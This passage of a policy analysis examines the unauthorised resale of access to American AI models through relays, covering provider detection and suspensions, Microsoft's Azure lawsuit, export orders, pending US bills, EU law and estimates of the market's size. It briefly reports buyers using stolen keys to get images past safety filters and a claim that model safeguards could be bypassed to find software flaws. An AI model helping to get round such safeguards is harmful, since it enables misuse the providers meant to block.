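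Even a good detector flags many innocent customers when relay accounts are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 10,000 of which belong to relays. If its detector finds 90% of the relays and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 9,000 relays and 9,900 innocent customers. Closing every flagged account would hurt more innocent customers than relays. Asking the holders of flagged accounts for identity documents is gentler, and Free Press Journal notes reports that Anthropic does this with accounts it finds suspicious.

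**Shared indicators.** Anthropic says that it works with its partners to find and ban accounts. A provider that closes a reseller's account can share the card number, email address and network address with other providers, warning them before the reseller opens an account there. A match shows that the same card or server has been used twice but not who controls it, and a mistaken entry can lead several providers to cut off an innocent customer at once. Prompts are harder to share. Anthropic's terms treat them as the customer's confidential information, which it may generally show only to its own staff, agents and advisers unless the law requires wider disclosure. A provider that recognised distillation from a customer's prompts might therefore be unable to show them to a rival.

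**Restricted release.** A provider can also keep its strongest models off general sale. Anthropic offered its Mythos Preview model to chosen organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, which it later extended to about 150 more in over fifteen countries. Anthropic can investigate who owns a few hundred organisations, but it could never do so for millions of accounts. It still depends on each member to control its own staff, and useful customers unknown to Anthropic have to wait.

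### Chinese companies' use of American models

In July 2026 the Financial Times tested these controls by asking people inside Chinese companies which tools they used. Ant, the payments company, had given employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* relays the account of five employees the newspaper interviewed, who said that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, did not supply Claude but let engineers claim personal subscriptions as expenses. Free Press Journal's summary adds that some companies used foreign subsidiaries to buy Claude through cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure.

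The evidence comes from unnamed people, but Anthropic did not dispute it in its published reply. The company restated its ban and described its efforts to detect breaches. The newspaper said the reported practices broke Anthropic's terms but apparently did not break American or Chinese law.

None of these practices is an obvious case of resale. Ant gave its staff access rather than selling it, and ByteDance's engineers were paying customers. A law against resale would miss both unless it defined resale to include supplying access to an affiliate, and that definition would also cover every multinational that buys software centrally for its offices. Identity checks would not resolve the ByteDance case either, because an engineer could show a genuine passport and the ownership rule covers companies, not their employees.

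A cloud company authorised to resell Anthropic's models has the contract, the customer's billing details and often a sales team, so it is better placed than Anthropic to find out who owns a customer. But it has less reason to check, because the ownership rule is Anthropic's and the cloud company would lose some of the revenue from any customer it refused. The findings do not show whether Microsoft failed to detect who owned the subsidiaries or did not check. Either way, approving a reseller did not ensure that Anthropic's conditions were applied to the buyer.

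A week later the Financial Times published a second report. OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2026). All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) explains that the sales were legal because American export controls apply to particular entities and places, and Singapore is not restricted. Google defended its protections and argued that geographical limits are not enough on their own, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026).

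A subsidiary that Anthropic refuses can become a customer of OpenAI, so Anthropic gives up the revenue and the subsidiary still gets a frontier model. If the aim is to keep frontier models from certain companies, a condition in a public licence has an advantage over private terms because it would bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google equally. But OpenAI and Google know who these customers are and can watch their accounts. If every provider turned the subsidiaries away, some of the subsidiaries' engineers would presumably look for less visible sellers. Whether that is worse depends on how well the providers watch the accounts they have.

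### Suspensions and lawsuits

Providers usually respond to a breach by suspending the account. Anthropic may do so as soon as it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users has broken the rules. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem, but accepts no liability for the customer's losses during the suspension. Suspension is quick and works across borders, and the provider doesn't need to know the customer's real name. A suspended relay loses an account and any balance on it, while a company that has built Claude into its product may find that the product stops working.

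Damages for breach of contract would add little to the penalty F in the earlier price formula. Anthropic's terms send most disputes to private arbitration, in San Francisco or Dublin, after 45 days of informal talks. They also cap what either side can recover at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and they exclude lost revenue and profits. If a relay paid Anthropic $20,000 in a year and sold access worth $100,000 at official prices, Anthropic could recover at most $20,000. A relay that ran on free credits might owe nothing. The cap does not apply when the customer has to cover a third party's claim against Anthropic, and a judge or arbitrator may not let a customer who lied to open an account rely on it. Either side can also ask a court to order the other to stop the breach. Still, the pressure on relays comes mainly from suspensions, which raise p.

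The main lawsuit against resellers, which Microsoft filed in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, did not rest on breach of contract. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people over its Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft, the group collected API keys belonging to paying customers, wrote software that let others use them, and resold the access. Buyers then made images that the service's safety filters should have blocked.

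Microsoft brought claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work. It also brought claims under trademark law, the federal racketeering statute, and Virginia's law on trespass and interference with contracts. The court quickly let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the matter to criminal investigators.

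The seizure was the useful part of the case because it took away the group's website before Microsoft knew the defendants' names, whereas collecting damages from four people in four countries would be slow at best. The case also shows that American law already gives providers strong tools against sellers of stolen credentials. These tools work less well against relays that buy their own access, because most of Microsoft's claims depended on stolen keys or defeated safeguards rather than on resale itself. A statute that made unlicensed resale an offence would fill that gap and could give courts a clearer basis for seizing a relay's website.

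### Errors, privacy and rivals

Providers sometimes block users by mistake, and those users can do little about it. OpenAI acknowledges that a user in a supported country may still see the error message for an unsupported one, and that travellers may have trouble logging in. Anthropic offers an appeal form to people who think it has banned them wrongly, but its own Safeguards team decides the appeal. A customer who disagrees with the decision can go to arbitration, which would cost most individuals far more than the account is worth. A licensing authority would make mistakes too, but in most countries a court could review them.

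Identity checks reduce privacy, mainly for honest users. Anthropic's contractor, Persona, collects and stores the documents and selfies. Anthropic does not store them, but it sets the rules for their use and can view them when it reviews an appeal. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its safety and legal obligations, does not train models on it, and discloses it to outsiders only when the law requires. These safeguards are reasonable, but users cannot verify them, and people cannot change their faces if their selfies leak. If a licence required every reseller to run its own checks, hundreds of small companies might hold passport scans. A legislature could avoid this by letting a few specialist firms do the checks and give resellers only the results.

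The ability to cut off resellers also gives a provider power over those owned by its competitors. In August 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which develops the rival Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor, a coding tool that offered models from several providers. On August 28, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on November 12, using a clause that let it cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. It also withheld future models from Cursor. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It said Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now also part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms.

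Those are serious reasons, and OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract provided for. But OpenAI was also in a long feud with Musk, who had sued it for $150 billion and lost because he filed too late. OpenAI did not allege that Cursor itself had done anything wrong, and no independent party examined whether it had.

Cursor had other suppliers to fall back on. Within hours, Anthropic announced that it would increase the computing power behind Claude in Cursor, according to a report carried by Euronext. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) cites a co-founder's estimate that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, and notes that users could still connect their own OpenAI keys for some features. A reseller that relied on a single provider would have been in a much weaker position.

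OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It extended Cursor's access when the November deadline arrived, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds its newest ones. The news report *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the deal includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX can use the models and their answers. Clubic's French report *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI has explained neither the protections nor its change of mind. Other resellers therefore cannot tell what they would have to promise to keep their access if a competitor of OpenAI bought them.

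## Laws and bills that reach resale in the United States and Europe

Neither the US Congress nor the European Union has passed a law specifically about resellers of AI models. General laws on fraud, advertising, exports and personal data already cover parts of the trade, and several bills before Congress would cover more of it.

### Stolen keys, false names and false claims

In the United States, two federal criminal laws already cover the sale of access through stolen keys. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Microsoft used against the Azure group, forbids unauthorised access to computers. The other law forbids trafficking in stolen account codes, which seem to include API keys.

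A relay that pays for its own accounts is harder to prosecute. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone with permission to obtain information from a computer does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by obtaining it for an improper purpose. A relay owner who opens an account under their own name and resells access has therefore probably broken only the contract.

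Lying to get the account is riskier. In Kousisis v. United States (2025), the Supreme Court upheld fraud convictions over painting contracts that a company had won with false statements, even though the state got the work it paid for. By the same reasoning, a relay owner who gave Anthropic a false name and country might commit wire fraud despite paying every bill, but a court would first have to accept that access to a model counts as property.

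Model substitution falls under consumer law because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. The commission generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of that section, but it can seek fines under its 2024 rule against impersonating businesses. A relay that falsely claimed to be an official Anthropic partner would break that rule.

These laws do not cover a reseller that admits it has no permission and delivers the model it advertises. They are also hard to enforce against a reseller's owner in Shenzhen. Export controls and sanctions are easier to enforce in that case because they bind the American companies that deal with the owner.

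### The export order of June 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires licences to export certain goods, software and technology. It can also require a licence for a particular export by sending a private letter to one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

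On June 12, 2026, the department sent Anthropic a letter of this kind about its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring the models to a foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

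Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners for Mythos 5 on June 26 and ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). For most customers, the licence requirement worked as an 18-day ban.

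The order matters for resale because it treated remote use of a model as an export. If that is correct, an American reseller could need a licence to serve a customer in Toronto. American law would also apply to a Singapore reseller that passed access on to a customer in Shenzhen, because that would be a re-export. The department could then require licences for much of the foreign resale trade without a new statute. The rule would still be hard to apply, since providers often do not know even their direct customers' nationality.

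Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions the legal theory that such access is an export. A person who uses Fable through an API does not receive the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or its source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a "release" of it. Mayer Brown adds that in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls when no technology or source code was transferred.

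The department's best reply is probably that selling a model's answers may come close to handing over the technology if a laboratory can copy much of the model's ability from them, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, yet the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner the finished program in the United States as an export.

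The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower theory, under which an individual answer is controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. This theory would avoid the argument over release, but the June order covered whole models. It would also work poorly for resale, because a reseller would have to examine each answer to know whether it needed a licence.

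A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued over the order on June 23. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later announced that the models no longer needed a licence for export or re-export, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not concede that remote use had never been an export, so the withdrawal did not settle that argument.

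### Customer checks in the cloud trade

The closest American design for regulating resellers is a January 2024 Commerce Department proposal to make companies that rent out computing infrastructure verify their customers' identities. It would have made American cloud companies responsible for their foreign resellers, without requiring resellers to hold a permit or register.

Each cloud company would have had to write a customer identification programme, find out which customers were foreign, and collect their names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and network addresses. For business customers, it would also have had to identify the people who owned or controlled them. Its foreign resellers would have had to run similar programmes, and it would have had to cut off any that failed to do so. It would have had to certify its own compliance to the department every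 year. Officials could also have restricted accounts from particular countries or people.

The government would have had to supervise only the American companies at the top of the chain, without needing power over a reseller in Singapore. The same arrangement could work for AI models, with Anthropic requiring each approved foreign reseller to check its customers. It would do little about a relay that opens accounts as an ordinary customer and doesn't disclose that it resells access.

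The proposal would not have covered the sale of tokens. It applied to services on which customers can run software they choose, whereas an API customer sends requests to a model that the provider has chosen and installed. A foreign company that used Claude through its Amazon account would probably have gone through the check, but only because it also rented infrastructure from Amazon.

Cloud companies and their trade groups objected to the cost and warned that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds. Two further objections apply equally to AI models. Criminals can supply stolen identities, and a company cannot learn which customers are foreign without also questioning domestic ones, so a rule aimed at foreigners reduces everyone's privacy.

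The department had not finalized the proposal when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the part that would have required reports on foreign customers training large AI models. The proposed identity checks kept their legal basis because they rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021.

The department has since put similar duties into its export rules for chips. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), companies seeking licences for certain chip exports must show that the buyer will check its customers and keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. They must also list remote users in Macau and seven countries, including China and Russia. The licences cover the chips but not the models that run on them.

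In November 2026 BIS extended the approach to data centres abroad. Its rule requires a licence when someone knows that covered chips are going to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers access through an intermediary, and that BIS expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's customer checks. A data centre's refusal to provide enough information is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve.

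The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule does not define remote access, but the term usually means renting capacity on another company's chips. A relay's customers share chips with thousands of others, so few could come near the threshold even if buying tokens counted as remote access. A laboratory that bought answers on an enormous scale would be harder to judge.

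### The House report and the White House memo

In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China published a report that treated relays as part of the supply chain for distillation. The report identified two public programs for forwarding requests and three operators that offered closed American models to customers including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and two leading universities, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The committee recommended referring distillation cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. It also wanted the Commerce Department to consider adding three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, to its Entity List of foreign organisations that generally cannot receive controlled American exports without a licence.

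The report also argued that weak penalties lead brokers and service providers to treat serious violations as "a tolerable cost of doing business" (quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*). In the price formula, this would mean that the penalty, F, is too small. But blacklisting DeepSeek would not directly punish the operator that sold it access.

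In a White House memo on April 23, Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distil American models. The administration promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The memo is a policy statement and imposes no penalties or duties on resellers. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, thought the promises reasonable but too weak to stop Chinese laboratories, and compared them to measures that had failed during two decades of intellectual property theft.

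According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the administration had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation as of mid-October.

### The bills before Congress

| Bill | Kind of measure | Progress | Treatment of resellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Licence | Passed the House, January 2026 | Not named, but covers those who provide remote access |
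| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Sanction | Approved by a House committee, April 2026 | Names foreign sellers and brokers of certain accounts |
| Cloud Security Act | Voluntary reporting | Introduced June 2026 | Lets cloud companies report suspected misuse |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Antitrust protection | Introduced July 2026 | Lets AI companies share warnings |
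| BLADE Act | Sanction | Introduced August 2026 | Targets foreign organisations that distil models |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Guidance | Introduced October 2026 | Invites sellers of AI to help write standards |

**Remote access.** The Remote Access Security Act is the bill most likely to produce a licensing system. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by November 17, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The bill's sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad.

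The bill's wording is broader than that aim. It would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's use of any item under American export jurisdiction over a network, if the Secretary decides the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Model weights could be such an item. The bill also covers providing remote access, so a licence requirement for a model could bind a reseller as well as its customer. If enacted, the bill would supply the authority that the June order seemed to assume.

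Under the bill, a company could break the rules through negligence, although criminal liability would still require the higher level of intent in current law. A reseller that never asked where its customers were could therefore face civil penalties. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that JPMorgan expects enforcement against rented chips could require Asian cloud companies to verify customers and obtain licences. Token sellers might have to do the same, depending on how the Secretary used the power.

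**Blacklisting and sanctions.** Representative Bill Huizenga's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* comes closest to naming relays. It defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign entity that knowingly creates, sells, brokers or otherwise provides accounts that let "entities of concern" get around a model owner's location restrictions. Entities of concern include any foreign person located in China or Russia, such as a student in Chengdu. A relay can fit the definition even if none of its customers distils a model.

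The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would have the government identify offenders within 180 days. Officials would then vote on adding some of them to the Entity List, and the President could freeze others' property under U.S. jurisdiction. A public list would name those who had carried out distillation attacks but not the relays that merely supplied them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 after replacing the State Department with the Commerce Department as the lead agency, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the policy institute IAPS. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates spending of $35 million through 2031.

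The penalties do not match the definition. Sanctions apply only to entities of concern. The Entity List review covers relays anywhere abroad, but only if they have helped with a distillation attack.

| Relay | Customers | Entity List review | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Shenzhen | Students | No | Possible |
| In Shenzhen | A laboratory distilling Claude | Yes | Possible |
| In Hanoi, with no Chinese owner | Students | No | No |
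| In Hanoi, with no Chinese owner | A laboratory distilling Claude | Yes | No |
| In California, with an American owner | Either | No | No |

An Entity List entry might also do little to a relay. The entry restricts exports to the listed party, so if remote use of a model is not an export, it would not by itself stop anyone from selling the relay tokens. Sanctions would forbid the sale, but a relay owner could open another account under someone else's name. The bill would probably deter laboratories better than the individuals who sell to them, because larger companies with American suppliers, banks or investors have more to lose.

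The bill defines a distillation attack broadly enough to cover anyone who trains a model on a closed American model's answers when its terms forbid this. A German university that did so for a research paper would become an entity of concern, although sanctions would remain optional. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the general framework but recommends that Congress narrow the prohibited conduct, require stronger evidence and protect legitimate research. The bill exempts services that do nothing more than disguise a user's location for the sake of free expression.

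Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) defends making sanctions optional, so that the President can offer to withhold them if a laboratory changes its behaviour. The BLADE Act would instead direct the Commerce and Treasury departments to impose export controls and sanctions on every organisation listed for distillation, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026). Just Security also warns that blacklisting Chinese laboratories would make American cloud companies and API intermediaries screen their customers more carefully. That burden would fall on lawful resellers, since relays would ignore it.

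The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would help providers warn each other about suspicious accounts. Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust law has limited such exchanges. Under the bill, companies could share threat information, but they would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and prove that their conduct qualified for protection, and boycotts would stay illegal (Office of Senator Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). OpenAI could then more safely tell Anthropic about a relay's payment card, but a joint decision to refuse a lawful aggregator would carry much more legal risk.

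**Federal guidance.** Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on October 22. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for preventing them. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that NIST would have to separate attacks from the legitimate sharing that open models depend on. NIST could consult businesses that sell or license AI, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. An aggregator could therefore help write the guidance, and a provider could later make compliance a condition of resale.

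The main proposals on frontier model safety, including the FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE AI, concentrate on developers. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the revised FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum for safeguards and generally leave states free to enforce laws at least as protective. A relay that trains no models has no obvious duties under laws of this kind. A regulator with power over a model's release could still reach resale indirectly, for example by requiring the developer to control who sells access to it.

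Any of these bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment have won approval for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Neither Huizenga's bill nor the Remote Access Security Act is among them, although Huizenga filed his bill's text as an amendment to the defence bill in June. Democrats will control both chambers in January, but several of the bills have bipartisan support, so they could easily be reintroduced.

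### Identity checks under American law

Many of these measures would depend on someone checking who the customers are. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described the drawback of such checks to a Senate committee, explaining that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use (Toner, 2026). Resellers face the same trade-off but have less reason to be cautious.

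Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that the United States require providers of computing power to check the customers who use the largest amounts. A high threshold spares students and small firms, and training a frontier model takes so much computing power that few developers could stay below it. A similar threshold for tokens would be easier to avoid. According to Uren, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. A relay could also split its purchases across many accounts to stay below the threshold.

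A law requiring identity checks also raises a constitutional question that a provider's own policy does not. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. Someone who had to show a passport before reading a model's answers could argue that this requirement also discourages lawful reading. The government could cite Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), in which the Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites. But that case concerned keeping material from children, so a rule for all users of a general tool would need a different justification. A check limited to dangerous capabilities or very large purchases would be easier to defend.

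### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A distributor makes somebody else's AI system available in the EU, and a deployer uses a system in its work. The Act also distinguishes models from systems. Claude, for example, is a model, and it becomes part of a system when a company adds a component such as a chat window.

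| Business | Likely role | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, selling Claude | Provider of a model | Documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data |
| Tutoring app that runs on Claude | Provider of a system | Must tell users they are dealing with AI |
| Shop that resells the tutoring app | Distributor | Checks on the product if the system is high-risk |
| Relay that only forwards API requests | No clear role | Few or no duties under the Act |
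| School that uses the tutoring app | Deployer | Duties that depend on the use |

A relay that only forwards requests falls into a gap in the EU AI Act because the Act's definition of a distributor covers AI systems but not models. A relay that added a chat website would probably become the provider of a system. Its main duty would be to tell visitors that they were talking to a machine, which they would already know. The Act does not require it to disclose how its requests reach the model or to check who its customers are. The provider of an app that marked exams would have far heavier duties, including registering it in an EU database, because the Act treats that use as high-risk.

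Other European laws matter more for relays. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics, which would include the model behind an answer. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts what a reseller may do with prompts that contain personal data, and it can apply to a seller outside the EU that targets people inside it. A relay that secretly sold logs of those prompts would be very unlikely to have a lawful basis for doing so. Both laws are prohibitions and are hard to enforce against an anonymous seller in another country.

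The EU already requires some disclosure and registration. Under the E-Commerce Directive, an online business established in a member state must publish its name, address and contact details. The NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires cloud companies, generally those of medium size or larger, to register with national authorities. A large aggregator could arguably count as one, but an individual running a relay would fall below the size limit.

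A national licence for resellers would conflict with the EU's E-Commerce Directive, which bars member states from requiring prior authorisation specifically for online services. In 2024 the Court of Justice also ruled that Italy could not require online intermediaries established in other member states to join an Italian register. A licence for resellers of AI models would therefore almost certainly have to come from the EU itself.

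## The unauthorised market, from scans, payments and interviews

Most of these laws would do little unless officials could find relays and the businesses that supply them. Researchers and reporters have tried to map the trade from outside by scanning the internet for relay servers, following payments, and interviewing buyers and sellers. They largely agree on how the trade works but give widely different estimates of its size.

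### Counting relays

The largest count comes from Team Cymru, which sells internet traffic data to security teams and so has an interest in threats that such data can reveal. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*, reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relays from eight days of scanning data. The count later passed 80,000, but the company had kept searching, so the increase does not mean that the trade grew sevenfold.

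The scan counted servers, which are a poor guide to the number of sellers, because one seller can run dozens of servers and someone may install the same software only to share a subscription with colleagues. The scan probably also missed many relays. Of the first 10,867 it found, all but 58 ran one open-source program or its predecessor, which suggests that Team Cymru was mainly recognising those two programs. Unit 42 had found many relays running other software.

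Reporting from Beijing gives a rough number of sellers. 안 (2026), *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a Korean newspaper column summarising work by the technology news site The Information, puts it between several thousand and tens of thousands. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*, which draws on the same work at third hand, gives only "tens of thousands". Both say that six of about 30 tenants in one office building in Haidian, Beijing's university district, sell access to American models. Neither mentions that The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* attributes that count to one occupant of the building.

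Many relays seem to be small. *Free tokens for sale*, by the identity company Okta, describes two relays that accidentally exposed their customer totals. One had 881 users and the other fewer than 1,000. If all 80,000 servers had 881 users each, relays would serve about 70 million people, which is implausible for a trade that mostly sells coding help. Team Cymru examined 304 relays hosted in the United States and found just over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connecting to them, or about 13 per relay. The number of customers per relay may be higher, because one address can hide a whole office or another reseller.

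Nobody has measured the trade's revenue. One blogger, gogoduck912, suggests ten times OpenRouter's $50 million a year, without giving a basis for the multiple.

The figures for Russia are firmer, but they are estimates by GPTunneL, a lawful Russian aggregator that competes with unauthorised sellers, reported in Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Оборот серого рынка для доступа к ИИ достиг 150 млн рублей* (2026). About 50 sole traders were selling Russian businesses access through Chinese relays by the end of the summer, together taking 100 to 150 million roubles a month. Lawful Russian aggregators took about 700 million roubles in August. If these numbers are roughly right, the sole traders had between 13% and 18% of the combined total, even though some offered discounts of up to 90%. Most business spending went to sellers that trade openly, as supporters of licensing hope it will. But the lawful total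 may include sales of Russian models, and a seller can be lawful in Russia without having OpenAI's or Anthropic's permission.

### What the traffic shows

Team Cymru also found that, over eight days in late August, the Chinese and Hong Kong addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes to the 304 relays and downloaded more than seven. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1.

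The company said that so much data could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, and it has described distillation as one of the most consequential abuses of relays. However, its researchers could see only the size and direction of the traffic, not the prompts or answers, so they could not confirm distillation or any other abuse.

The lopsided ratio is weak evidence. Ordinary programming produces far more upload than download, because a coding assistant resends the conversation and source code at every step and may get back a single short command. A laboratory that sent short questions and collected long answers would download more than it uploaded, but the traffic of one that collected coding sessions as training data would look just like that of a group of programmers. If a relay sells its logs, the programmers' own sessions may be the training data.

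If both measurements cover the same eight days, the 81 gigabytes sent directly to Anthropic's API were only about 0.6% of what customers uploaded. The rest may have gone to other companies' models or through further intermediaries. A provider that blocked every address on Team Cymru's list would stop the relays that connect directly, but not those that go through a second server.

### Following the money

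Customers pay relays, and relays pay providers. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) studies the first of these payments. Chainalysis sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has a commercial reason to look for crimes that involve cryptocurrency. It surveyed 100 relays and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which are digital coins pegged to an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Relays also took ordinary money through WeChat and Alipay.

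The survey recorded which payment methods sellers accept, so it doesn't show how often buyers use each one. *中國AI黑市繞道串接美頂級模型 四成交易用加密幣洗錢付款* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the findings, presents the figure in its headline as 40% of transactions, which Chainalysis did not claim.

Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets it suspects of Chinese links rise above normal in the days after an American company releases a new model, but it accepts that the data cannot confirm why. The rise could come from a laboratory distilling the new model or from thousands of programmers trying it. Chainalysis describes relays as a way around American export controls, but the regional blocks that relays evade are largely the providers' own policies.

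The second payment, to the provider, needs a card that works abroad. The Economist's *The AI boom meets a new kind of crypto scam* investigates cards that draw on a stablecoin balance and work wherever Visa or Mastercard does. Spending on them passed $1.1 billion in August 2026, three times the figure a year earlier. Crystal Intelligence, another analytics firm, found that nearly seven in ten providers of such cards had weak identity checks or none. One of The Economist's reporters got a card within minutes from a seller that promised not to ask for documents.

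Stablecoin cards have lawful uses, especially for people in countries with unstable currencies, and The Economist could not establish how much of the spending goes on AI. A source at an American card company said it had observed a user with a Chinese identity document spending $50,000 on ChatGPT subscriptions through Apple's Bolivian app store. The same source guessed that a "substantial amount" of all stablecoin card spending pays for unauthorised AI access, but that is one person's estimate for an entire industry.

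### The supply chain

Zilan Qian's study for the newsletter ChinaTalk gives the fullest account of who does what in the trade. It draws on informal conversations and desk research, so it is better evidence of how the trade is organised than of the size of each part. Qian describes a chain of specialists, most of whom never deal with one another directly.

| Link in the chain | What it contributes | Evidence |
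|---|---|---|
| Account merchants | Accounts opened in bulk or bought from others | Qian's interviews; two sell openly as sponsors of relay software |
| Phone and identity services | Foreign phone numbers and people who pass identity checks | Qian's interviews; The Information's reporting |
| Card and payment services | Ways to pay a foreign provider | The Economist's investigation |
| Network services | Connections that hide the relay's location | Seven sponsors of relay software |
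| Relays | Forwarding, billing and replacement of closed accounts | Scans, surveys and sellers' own websites |
| Secondary resellers | Small packages for individual buyers | Qian's earlier study of online shops |

The sponsors in the table are independent evidence for Qian's account. The program that most of the relays found by Team Cymru ran lists 26 commercial sponsors on its public page. Fifteen sell access to AI models through relays, seven sell connections that run through household internet lines, and two sell accounts. The other two are a delivery network built for relay traffic and a reseller of image and video generation. The sponsorships show that these businesses exist and regard relay operators as customers, but not how much they sell.

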